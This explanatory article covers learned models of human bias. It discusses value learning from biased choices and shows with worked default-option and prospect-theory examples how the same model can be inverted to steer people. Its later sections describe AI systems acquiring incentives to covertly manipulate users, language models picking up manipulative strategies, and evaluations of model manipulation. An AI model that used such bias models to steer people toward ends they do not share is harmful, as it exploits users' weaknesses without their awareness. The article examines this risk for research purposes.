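# Learned models of human bias: inferring what people want and manipulating what they choose

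## What is a learned model of human error, and why would an AI system need one?

A learned model of human error is a part of an AI system that uses records of past behaviour to predict where people's choices or answers will differ from what they want or from the truth. Researchers build such models mainly for value learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices, answers or ratings so that a system can act on it. People often choose badly by their own standards, and a system that assumes every choice reflects what the person wants will learn their mistakes as preferences.

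Gym memberships are a well-documented case. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. On average, they gave up about $600 in savings.

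Suppose a budgeting assistant tries to work out what one of these members wants from her bank statement. If it assumes that she chooses well, it has to conclude that something in the contract is worth an extra 7 dollars a visit to her, and it might look for more contracts like it. A friend who knows that people tend to overrate their future diligence would probably guess that she signed up expecting to go far more often than she does. From the same bank statement, the friend would infer that she wants to exercise and might welcome the cheaper pass or some encouragement to go.

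A human model is any part of an AI system that predicts how people judge, choose or respond. The friend's knowledge corresponds to a bias model, a narrower kind of human model that describes how people's choices or answers systematically depart from what they want or from the truth.

### Noise and bias

The standard technique for inferring wishes from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward function, a numerical score for how much a person wants each outcome, that would explain what the person did. To get from actions back to rewards it needs some assumption about how people turn wants into actions, and the usual assumption is that they choose well apart from random slips. For two options A and B, with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the formula is

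$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, the person picks the better option almost every time. If A is better by one unit and $\beta$ is 1, the person picks A about 73 percent of the time.

The main problem with this formula is that it equates what a person picks most often with what they prefer, because for any $\beta$ above zero it predicts that they pick the better option more than half the time. That inference is sound if errors are random noise, which averages out, but a cognitive bias pushes choices in the same direction each time. A learner using the formula therefore mistakes the bias for a preference, and more data strengthens the mistaken inference. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) defines a cognitive bias as a systematic pattern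 of deviation from rationality and puts the number of catalogued biases at about 200. They include the framing effect (the wording of a statement changes its perceived value), anchoring (an arbitrary reference point pulls a judgement towards itself) and status quo bias (people leave things as they are).

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could accurately predict this person's next cigarette and still miss what the person values. The paper's method allows for the possibility that the person is mistaken or tempted. It models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. With $k=1$, 100 dollars now is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the 100. If both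 rewards are thirty days further away, their values are about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the 110. But when the thirtieth day arrives, the person prefers the 100 again.

In their simulated town, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given a sequence of moves $a$, the method scores every candidate description $\theta$ of the person, covering tastes, beliefs, strength of discounting, foresight and noise, by Bayes' rule:

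$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

A description gains probability to the extent that it makes the observed moves likely. In one test, the simulated person ate at the donut shop two times out of three. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. The figure should be only a little above even, because three meals are little evidence and random noise could also explain them. When Evans and colleagues showed Alice's and Beth's routes to 120 people who had seen earlier trips to the café, they also rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation.

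Chatbot developers face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons using the two-option formula above, usually with one fixed $\beta$ for every rater and every question. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested the effect of systematic errors by raters. They built training data in which a simulated rater preferred the typical biased answer three times out of four. A small open language model, Mistral-7B, answered 42.4 percent of the test questions correctly before this training and about 1.8 percent after it. Other fixed values of $\beta$ did no better. They then had a second language model estimate how likely it was that bias had influenced each choice, and lowered $\beta$ for the comparisons where that seemed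 likely. With this change, the trained model answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly.

The repair depended on how well the second model detected each bias. For the four kinds of bias that it detected at close to chance, accuracy rose by a point at most. Error was also easy to define because the questions had correct answers, which don't exist for someone's preferences about holidays or careers.

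People's frequent choices can fail to reveal what they want even when no bias is involved. A newcomer to a city may take bad routes home for weeks because they don't yet know the streets. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer preferences from people who are still learning to act well. They prove that some methods come with guarantees in this setting and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

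### How researchers fit a bias model

The training data is a table of decisions. Each row records the options, how they were presented (order, wording, which one was the default), the person's earlier choices, and what the person chose this time. The model takes everything except that last item and outputs a probability for each option. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the likelihood of the choices people actually made, in practice by raising the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave those choices. A choice that the model gave a probability of 0.9 lowers the sum by about 0.1, while one that it gave 0.1 lowers it by 2.3, so training penalizes the model heavily when it confidently predicts the wrong choice.

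This procedure yields a predictor of choices. Even a perfect predictor would not be a bias model, because nothing in the table marks which choices were mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by modelling a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions and contains all the person's biases. The planner is a neural network trained to match observed behaviour.

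Psychologists have described hundreds of biases, but people's choices don't come labeled with the bias behind them. A system that assumes a particular bias in advance will therefore often assume the wrong one, which is a reason to learn the planner instead. Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student's mistake is the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long work will take. A system that assumed a different bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

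Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people moving around small grids, some short-sighted, some overconfident, and some prone to temptation, with and without random noise. In one version, the network learned the person's planning habits from 7,000 tasks for which it was given the true rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. In another version, it was given no true rewards and started out as an imitation of a perfect planner. They measured how much of the available reward a system would collect for the person if it acted on the inferred rewards.

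| How the system treated the person | Share of available reward, average |
|---|---|
| Assumed a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assumed a perfect planner with random noise | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, no true rewards given | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner, some true rewards given | 89.5% |

Learning did better on average, but a neural network plans only approximately. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98.1 percent, while the network that had seen true rewards recovered 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed and recommend an approach between learning purely from data and assuming known biases.

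One variant in their appendix learned the planner and rewards together, without being given true rewards or starting from a perfect planner. For the perfectly planning person, it predicted 72.4 percent of moves in new grids, while no other variant passed 64 percent, but it recovered only 2.6 percent of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone cannot determine how much of what people do reflects their wishes and how much reflects error, even if the learner favours simple explanations. The learner therefore needs assumptions about people that no observation can supply.

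Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a person with a bias can reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational person, provided the learner models the bias correctly. Mistakes are informative when they vary with what the person wants. One example is a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares about speed, so an observer learns nothing about how much she values it. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and merges quietly if she cares less. In their simulation, with four possible sets of preferences, watching the most short-sighted driver removed about half of the learner's uncertainty, and watching the most far-sighted one removed almost none.

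In the same experiments, treating a biased person as merely noisy sometimes left the learner worse off than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was in many cases still much better than assuming noise. All of these people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, nobody has independent access to a real person's true reward, so nobody could check the inference. The case for bias models is therefore strong in principle but hard to confirm with real people.

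### Persuasion and manipulation

An older use of knowledge about how people err is to influence what they do. Steering means choosing what a person sees or receives to move their choice towards a target, for good or ill. Much steering is harmless, but it is hard to say when it becomes manipulation.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion using the example of a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer and commissions will rise, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion because she appeals openly to the staff's judgement and leaves the decision with them. Threatening to fire them is coercion, which takes away the acceptable alternatives, though the staff still understand why they comply. Manipulation differs from both because it interferes with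 how they make the decision. The paper defines it as hidden influence, which typically works by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide, such as cognitive biases.

By this account, good intentions do not stop an act from being manipulation. Your friends might know that you want to drink less and that you worry about your weight, and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. They have manipulated you, even if you stay sober as you wished. If they had waved a martini under your nose, they would only have tempted you, because you could see what they were doing.

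Not everyone accepts that manipulation must be hidden. The philosopher Anne Barnhill counts a blatant guilt trip as manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who sees the guilt trip coming can weigh it like any other pressure. Recent work on AI systems is similarly divided. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties manipulation to the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, whereas *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) ties it to bypassing the target's capacity to reason. A high-pressure pitch that hides nothing counts as manipulation under the second account but may not under the first.

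AI systems raise a further difficulty, because Susser and colleagues require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. An engagement-maximizing video service might draw people through a long series by playing on their reluctance to waste the hours already spent, without any engineer having planned it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, have such cases in mind when they describe manipulation along four axes:

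- **Incentive:** changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would earn the system more reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system's behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how that influence serves its objective. This is a claim about how the system works and implies nothing about a mind.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
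- **Harm:** the person would have been better off, on balance, without the system's action.

Each of these is hard to measure. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but lack the data or capacity to act on it. Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The person's earlier self is a poor baseline, since people change anyway and a good news service is supposed to change what its readers believe. Carroll and colleagues offer no single definition that settles these cases. A workable definition for AI systems, based on what the existing ones share, is steering people by exploiting their errors or weaknesses, typically covertly and for ends they do not share.

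On that definition, a manipulator needs to know a target's weaknesses. Susser and colleagues likewise observe that human manipulators must know something about a target's vulnerabilities and how to use them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe manipulation in the terms of value learning, as pushing people into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function. A bias model contains information about which situations those are. The budgeting assistant that understands why its user overpays for the gym could use that knowledge to help her cancel or to help the gym keep her as a member. Does an AI system that accurately learns how people err also gain the means to manipulate them, and can designers build one that understands people's errors without manipulating them?

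## Why can the same model serve to steer people?

The budgeting assistant can help either the member or the gym because both jobs require the same prediction. Its model outputs $P(c \mid w, b, f)$, the probability that a person makes choice $c$ given what they want ($w$), how they tend to err (their bias, $b$) and how someone presents the options (which economists call the frame, $f$).

Value learning inverts the model. The system has a record of what the person chose and how the options looked, and it works back to the wish with Bayes' rule:

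$$P(w \mid c, b, f) \propto P(c \mid w, b, f)\,P(w)$$

Steering maximizes the same model over presentations. Someone fixes a target choice $c^*$ and searches for the frame that makes it most likely:

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \sum_w P(c^* \mid w, b, f)\,P(w)$$

The sum averages over the wishes the person might have. Both formulas contain the same function, so a developer who has trained it for value learning can also use it to steer people by adding a search over frames.

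Whether the search helps the person depends on the target. If the target is the option they want, the search finds the presentation that makes them least likely to choose something else by mistake. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may support the person's interests if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if its main purpose is to meet an insurer's compliance rules.

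### An example with defaults

Suppose a website offers two plans, A and B, and preselects one. Let $u$ be how much a customer prefers A, and $b$ how strongly the default affects the choice. The log-odds of choosing A (the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's) are $u+b$ when A is the default and $u-b$ when B is. With the invented values $u=1$ and $b=2$, customers choose as follows.

| Default | Log-odds of A | Choose A | Choose B |
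|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| B | −1 | 27% | 73% |

A learner that ignores defaults and is trained only on choices where B was the default infers $u=-1$, which wrongly implies that the customer prefers B. A learner given $b=2$ adds it back and recovers $u=1$. A seller of B who knows about the bias makes B the default, which raises B's share from 5 to 73 percent.

The seller needs much less accuracy than the learner. It only needs to know whether $b$ is positive, because any positive $b$ means that B sells better as the default. The learner estimates $u$ by adding its estimate of $b$ to $-1$, so it gets the sign of $u$ right only if its estimate of $b$ is above 1. If it estimates $b$ at 0.8, it corrects in the right direction but still concludes that the customer prefers B. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* makes a similar point about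 nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any. The 2024 paper defines a nudge as something that raises the chance of the promoted option whatever the person's preferences, but finds no way to judge a nudge's effect on welfare without knowing the context.

The seller doesn't have to separate $u$ from $b$, and can instead try each default on some customers and compare the sales. A model that only predicts choices is also enough, as long as its training data covers both defaults. This matters for the proposal to build AI systems without human models, because a seller could steer customers quite well without anything a psychologist would call a model of bias.

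### Can a learner do without the bias model too?

A learner that has data from both defaults can average the log-odds. The average of 3 and −1 is 1, which equals $u$ because the bias cancels. A system could therefore randomize the default and learn what a person wants without storing a number for the bias.

Averaging the log-odds only works if the bias is additive and equally strong in both directions. If making A the default added 2 to the log-odds but making B the default subtracted 5, the two results would be 3 and −4. Their average is −0.5, so the learner would again get the sign wrong. Averaging the percentages doesn't work either, because the mean of 95 and 27 percent is 61 percent, which corresponds to a $u$ of about 0.45 rather than 1. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, note a similar problem with referendums, where randomizing between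 two wordings pulls the average vote share towards one half.

The records that let a learner average the bias away also let anyone who holds them calculate it, which is a kind of privacy problem. Half the difference between the two log-odds is $(3-(-1))/2 = 2$, which is $b$. A designer who doesn't want the system to contain the bias would also have to discard the separate results.

Data on pension enrolment show how different inferring what people want can be from steering what they choose. In 1998 a large health care and insurance firm began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Goldin and Reck report that 49.1 percent took part when they had to opt in, and 85.9 percent when they were enrolled by default. Those figures are enough for someone who only wants to raise enrolment.

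Estimating how many employees want the pension takes more assumptions. If the default never pushes anyone to choose the opposite, and people who reject the default are choosing what they want, then 49.1 percent want the pension, 14.1 percent don't, and the other 36.8 percent follow whichever default the firm sets. The share who want the pension could then be anywhere from 49.1 to 85.9 percent. Goldin and Reck get 77.7 percent if the people who follow the default have the same preferences as the other employees, and 75.0 percent if their preferences match those of colleagues of the same pay, age, sex and race. A model in which people follow the default when little is at stake for them gives 69.2 percent, and the additive formula above would give about 71 percent. All of these estimates fit the same two enrolment rates.

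Sometimes no amount of choice data can reveal which option a person prefers. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) studies a planner who first infers a person's preferences from framed choices and then picks the frame that leads to the fewest mistakes. In one example, a person is content with either of her two favourite options and takes whichever is listed first. Even after observing her choices under every possible order, the planner can't tell which of the two she likes better, so it can't find the best order for her. A seller of either option can still get her to choose it by listing it first.

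Another imagined person looks only at the first page of search results unless everything on it is unavailable. In Benkert and Netzer's example with four products, the planner can use two well-chosen first pages to learn which two products she likes best, and so which ones to put on the first page, without learning her full ranking. But Benkert and Netzer make the strong assumption that the planner already knows which kind of person it is dealing with.

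A learner that can only watch is in a worse position. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the picks. If a restaurant is good on half of the user's visits, and the user remembers 40 percent of the bad visits as good, the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose restaurant is good 70 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on the picks alone can tell these two users apart better than guessing, however long the observer watches.

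Their remedy is for the observer to intervene by forcing a run of bad results on one option and checking whether the user gives it up. An unbiased user does, while one with strong enough confirmation bias discounts the bad results and stays. The test works for biases that depend on what the user already believes, but it can fail for a fixed distortion like the one in the restaurant example. It also means deliberately giving people bad outcomes to find out how they err, so a system may have to influence people in order to learn what they want.

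### When the size of the bias matters

If a seller makes one decision for all customers and it costs nothing, knowing the sign of $b$ is enough. A seller with a limited budget also needs the size of $b$, to know which customers it can influence most. Take two customers who both have $u=1$. If $b$ is 2, switching the default from A to B raises the chance of a sale by 68 percentage points. If $b$ is 0.5, it raises the chance by about 20 points. The size of $b$ also lets the seller work out whether a discount would be cheaper than changing the default. Moving the default from A to B shifts the log-odds by $2b$, or 4 units in the original example, which is the same as making B itself 4 units more attractive.

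The strength of the wish also matters. A customer with $u=5$ and $b=2$ is as biased as the first one, but switching the default gains the seller less than 5 points because this customer strongly prefers A. The people who are easiest to steer are often nearly indifferent. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, use this to predict which groups will respond most to an intervention before anyone has tried it. People generally decide more slowly when they are nearly indifferent, so response times show which groups contain many such people. In data from an earlier experiment, the method correctly predicted the large majority of comparisons between groups.

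The same paper uses response times to infer what people want when defaults distort their choices. It assumes that each default pulls an indifferent person equally hard. The experiment it draws on also had a neutral version with no such pull, and the method's estimate came very close to the choices people made there. Response times can therefore help both to correct for a bias and to find the people who are easiest to influence.

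Marketing effects also differ from person to person. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) models labels such as "best-seller" as raising a product's perceived value by different amounts for different consumers. Some people may even react against a default, in which case the sign of $b$ differs between people and the seller needs a more detailed model of each person to steer them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for building models of individuals, but warns that a system with such a model could work out which arguments and framings are most likely to overcome a person's resistance.

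### A published example with risky choices

*Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (Wu, Cubuktepe et al., 2019) optimizes directly against a model of a person's bias. The model comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains, losses and chances. According to the theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With the settings in the paper's example, a 1 percent chance counts as nearly 6 percent. Doubling a reward also less than doubles how valuable it feels.

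In the example, a person chooses between two actions with uncertain payoffs. The first is worth 2.3 on average and the second 2.5. The person's biases make them seem worth about 2.07 and 1.86, so the person prefers the first, even though it is worth less. An observer with the right model of these biases could correct for the distortion.

Wu and colleagues use the model to manipulate what people choose. A defender has a fixed amount of a resource to divide among several places, and an opportunistic adversary goes wherever looks rewarding. Their algorithm searches for the allocation that leaves the adversary with the smallest actual reward, even though the adversary expects more. They illustrate it with police patrol hours and street crime. Many people would approve of tricking criminals this way, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who the target is.

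### Explicit and implicit bias models

The models discussed so far represent biases explicitly. The method of Evans and colleagues, for example, has a number for how strongly a person discounts the future, and an engineer can read that number or set it to zero. A system trained by trial and error can hold the same information without a number for it.

Suppose a sales page starts with no data about people. It shows some customers A as the default and others B, counts the sales of B, and gradually moves to whichever default sells more of B. It ends up with B as the default. The page stores two sales rates, 5 and 73 percent, and nothing labelled as a bias or a wish. Yet anyone who knows the formula can compute the bias, $b=2$, from those rates. A neural network trained this way on many pages and customers would spread the information over its weights, where it is much harder to find.

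Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does nearly as well as possible at a wide range of multi-step goals, its behaviour must encode the probabilities with which its actions lead to different results. To extract one of these probabilities, they have the agent bet on whether a given result will happen at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times in $n$ attempts at an action. They estimate the probability from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches bets. If the agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate for a result with probability 0.5 is off by at most 0.11.

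If the environment includes a person, and the goals depend on what that person does, these probabilities include how the person responds to each presentation. This extrapolates from the theorem, which assumes a finite environment that follows fixed rules and that the agent observes completely. People change, and much of what drives them is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that act partly at random, but it still requires fixed rules.

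The result shows that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent which pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need such a model. This fits the seller's case, where the seller was free to choose only the default and needed to know only which default works better.

According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, language models may also implicitly learn manipulative strategies from the human writing they are trained on and reproduce them without instruction.

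### From "can" to "will"

A system with a model of human bias will use it to steer people only if its actions affect their choices and its objective rewards the result. Tom Everitt and colleagues study such conditions with causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes how these diagrams show what a system has an incentive to control. Steering requires a path in the diagram from the system's action, through the person's choice, to the system's reward.

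If the budgeting assistant reads old bank statements and its developers score it on how well it infers what the member wanted, it cannot change the choices it is learning from. But if it decides which offers she sees and earns a commission when she renews, it can use its model of her biases to influence her choices and earn more.

A system can be rewarded for steering people even if its objective doesn't mention sales or any particular choice. Suppose a system sets the default option on a website, and its developers reward it for predicting what customers will pick. If its predictions can be right 95 percent of the time when option A is the default but only 73 percent when B is, it does better by choosing A. Customers happen to prefer A here, but the system would be steering them toward it because that makes their choices easier to predict.

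The objective of steering people can also come from someone who copies the model or sends it queries, even if the model has no incentive of its own to steer them. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), a paper on value learning, acknowledges that a better model of what someone likes to browse could make online scams more effective. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) warns that malicious actors could use a better understanding of people to manipulate them.

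Even when both conditions hold, training might not find the manipulative strategy, or an honest one might earn more reward. Some evidence suggests that the details of the reward matter. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading language models in six settings with several agents and found that manipulation was not a stable trait of a model. In one group of tasks, incentives written into the prompt made a difference only when they added a new reward, not when they restated the goal the model already had.

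## How well can current systems predict the mistakes people make?

The best learned models now predict people's choices better than psychologists' hand-built models do in experiments like those in the learned models' training data. They are much less reliable on new kinds of experiment. Accuracy also depends on whether the model is predicting a population or one person. In the earlier example with two plans, 73 percent of customers choose plan B when it is the default. A model that contains only this figure will predict quite closely how many of a thousand customers choose plan B, but its best guess about any single customer will be wrong 27 percent of the time.

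Most of this research scores models on all the choices people make, good and bad, but people make so many errors in these experiments that a model has to predict them to score well.

### Neural networks that imitate people

Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had 101 people press one of two buttons to win snacks. About two thirds of them had depression or bipolar disorder. One button won more often, and the better button varied between rounds. Standard learning models assume that a win makes people more likely to repeat their choice. Healthy participants and those with unipolar depression instead tended to switch after a win, a pattern the standard models cannot reproduce with any choice of parameters.

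A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of earlier presses and wins, learned this pattern from the data. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on all but one member of each group and had it predict the remaining person's choices. It did better than every model they compared it with, including one they had designed to allow for switching after a win.

*Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2022) used a similar network to predict choices in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. Its predictions matched the overall rate of cooperation almost perfectly, but it made errors in predicting individual players' moves.

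In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 problems in which people chose between gambles. Oh and Gobet (2026) recount in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories missed. It also rediscovered prospect theory's S-shaped curve for gains and losses.

### Centaur

Each of these networks handled one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on many kinds. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next response from the instructions and everything the participant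 has seen and done so far.

Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person did, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and psychologists' task-specific models 0.56. Centaur typically gave the person's actual response a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the psychologists' models. Centaur outperformed the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

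The comparison was somewhat unfair to the psychologists' models, because each had to use one set of parameters for all participants. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

Centaur also did better on tasks that were not in its training data:

| New task | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
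|---|---|---|---|
| A spaceship game retold with flying carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine game with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The first two are similar to tasks in Psych-101, which includes the original spaceship game and slot-machine games with other numbers of machines. The logic questions are a harder test because Binz and colleagues deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. According to The New York Times (2025), Centaur tended to correctly answer the questions people got right and fail the ones they found hard.

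### Criticism of Centaur

Some critics suspect that Centaur relies on a shortcut. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can predict the next choice quite well from the earlier ones alone. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat the psychologists' models even without a description of the task.

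Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur should then have predicted "J" throughout. It became less accurate at predicting the choices of people who had seen the real instructions, but it still predicted them better than the psychologists' models did. A model that makes little use of the instructions will predict much the same choices when they are reworded, so it is a poor guide to how a new wording would change what people choose.

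Oh and Gobet ran a broader test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models they trained on Psych-101. Removing the instructions reduced these models' advantage over guessing by only 16 percent. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did slightly worse than guessing. Earlier choices alone were not enough either. The shortcut therefore seems to explain much less than the critics feared, at least for these models, although the instructions matter surprisingly little.

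Namazova and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that a model can predict a person's choices well and still simulate that person badly. A model that predicts one choice at a time sees the person's real choice after each prediction, so its mistakes don't carry forward. To simulate a person, it has to continue from its own choices. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the odds swap after fifty rounds. Predicting that a player will repeat their last choice is right in most rounds, but a simulated player who follows this rule never changes machine. When Centaur played this game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all.

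They also found that Centaur behaved unlike people in a slot-machine task from its training data, where people explore more if they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur matched people on the same task, exploring a similar amount and scoring 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for people. The two groups measured different features of behaviour, so both results could be right. On a card-sorting test that was new to Centaur, a model designed for the test predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them.

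In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition. It recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people commonly recall about seven, according to a Science news story that Kritik Bakış republished in 2025 as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. This is a serious failure for a model of human error, since forgetting is one of the most common errors people make.

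*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mechanism for it. Marcel Binz agreed in The New York Times that Centaur is not yet a theory of the mind. But someone who only wants to influence choices doesn't need a theory. A seller, for example, can just compare sales under two default options.

The authors have said less about the other criticisms. Live Science asked them about a later critical study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. The authors' next paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), does offer more evidence that Centaur generalizes. It introduces Psych-201, a larger collection with data from 208,021 people. On tasks outside Centaur's training data, its predictions were better than the original model's by an average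 of 0.28 standard deviations, a modest gain.

### Predicting one person

The same paper tests whether personal details help a language model predict an individual. Before each transcript, Binz and colleagues added a short interview with any available information on the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results. This made almost no difference, with effects ranging from 0.02 standard deviations worse to 0.02 better. The effect was also small in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

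One possible reason is that the transcripts already contain the person's earlier choices in the same experiment, which may reveal more than their age or education. Oh and Gobet also note that researchers cannot follow participants in Psych-101 or Psych-201 from one experiment to another. A model trained on these datasets therefore cannot learn whether someone who is impatient with money is also careless with probabilities.

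Richer information seems to help more. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to have a language model answer survey questions in each person's place. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, participants also retook the survey two weeks later. The simulations matched participants' answers 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own. For someone who repeats 80 percent of their answers, a simulation at that level would get 68 percent right. But a survey of attitudes mostly measures what people think, so a model could predict the answers well without predicting when people will make mistakes.

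### Chatbot training makes models less like people

A language model first learns to predict text, much of which people wrote. Developers then train this base model to follow instructions and give correct answers, a step called post-training. Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions in three open-weight families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. Post-training made the models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison, by 0.11 standard deviations on average for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step.

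The effect is small, but it has grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. The gap was largest in language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

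These tests measure how closely a chatbot's own responses resemble a participant's, not how well it can predict other people's errors. A chatbot that plans a project realistically might still correctly predict that most students will miss the deadline. The results are a reason not to substitute a chatbot for a person, but they don't show that it lacks knowledge of human biases.

### Predicting responses to unfamiliar situations

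Oh and Gobet's clearest result is that a model's accuracy on familiar experiments is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Their eight main models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. On new participants in familiar experiments from Psych-101, all eight scored between 0.509 and 0.537. On eighteen experiments that were not in the training data, they scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and the largest model in each family did best.

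All fourteen models they trained beat the best language model without such training on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. Good predictions of familiar behaviour also take little computing power. With suitable settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched a 70-billion-parameter version of Centaur on Psych-101, and training each of the fourteen took between 3 and 49 hours on one graphics processor.

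Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs matters most when someone uses the model to search for the input with the best predicted result. A seller choosing between two defaults that customers have already seen needs predictions only for familiar inputs. Suppose the seller instead generates 100 new sales pages and picks the one with the highest predicted sales. If none of the pages works better than the old one, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the winning page will look about 25 points better than it is, because the search picks out the model's largest overestimate. With 10,000 pages, the exaggeration grows to almost 40 points. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, as it might be for familiar pages, the winner among 100 would look just 5 points better than it is.

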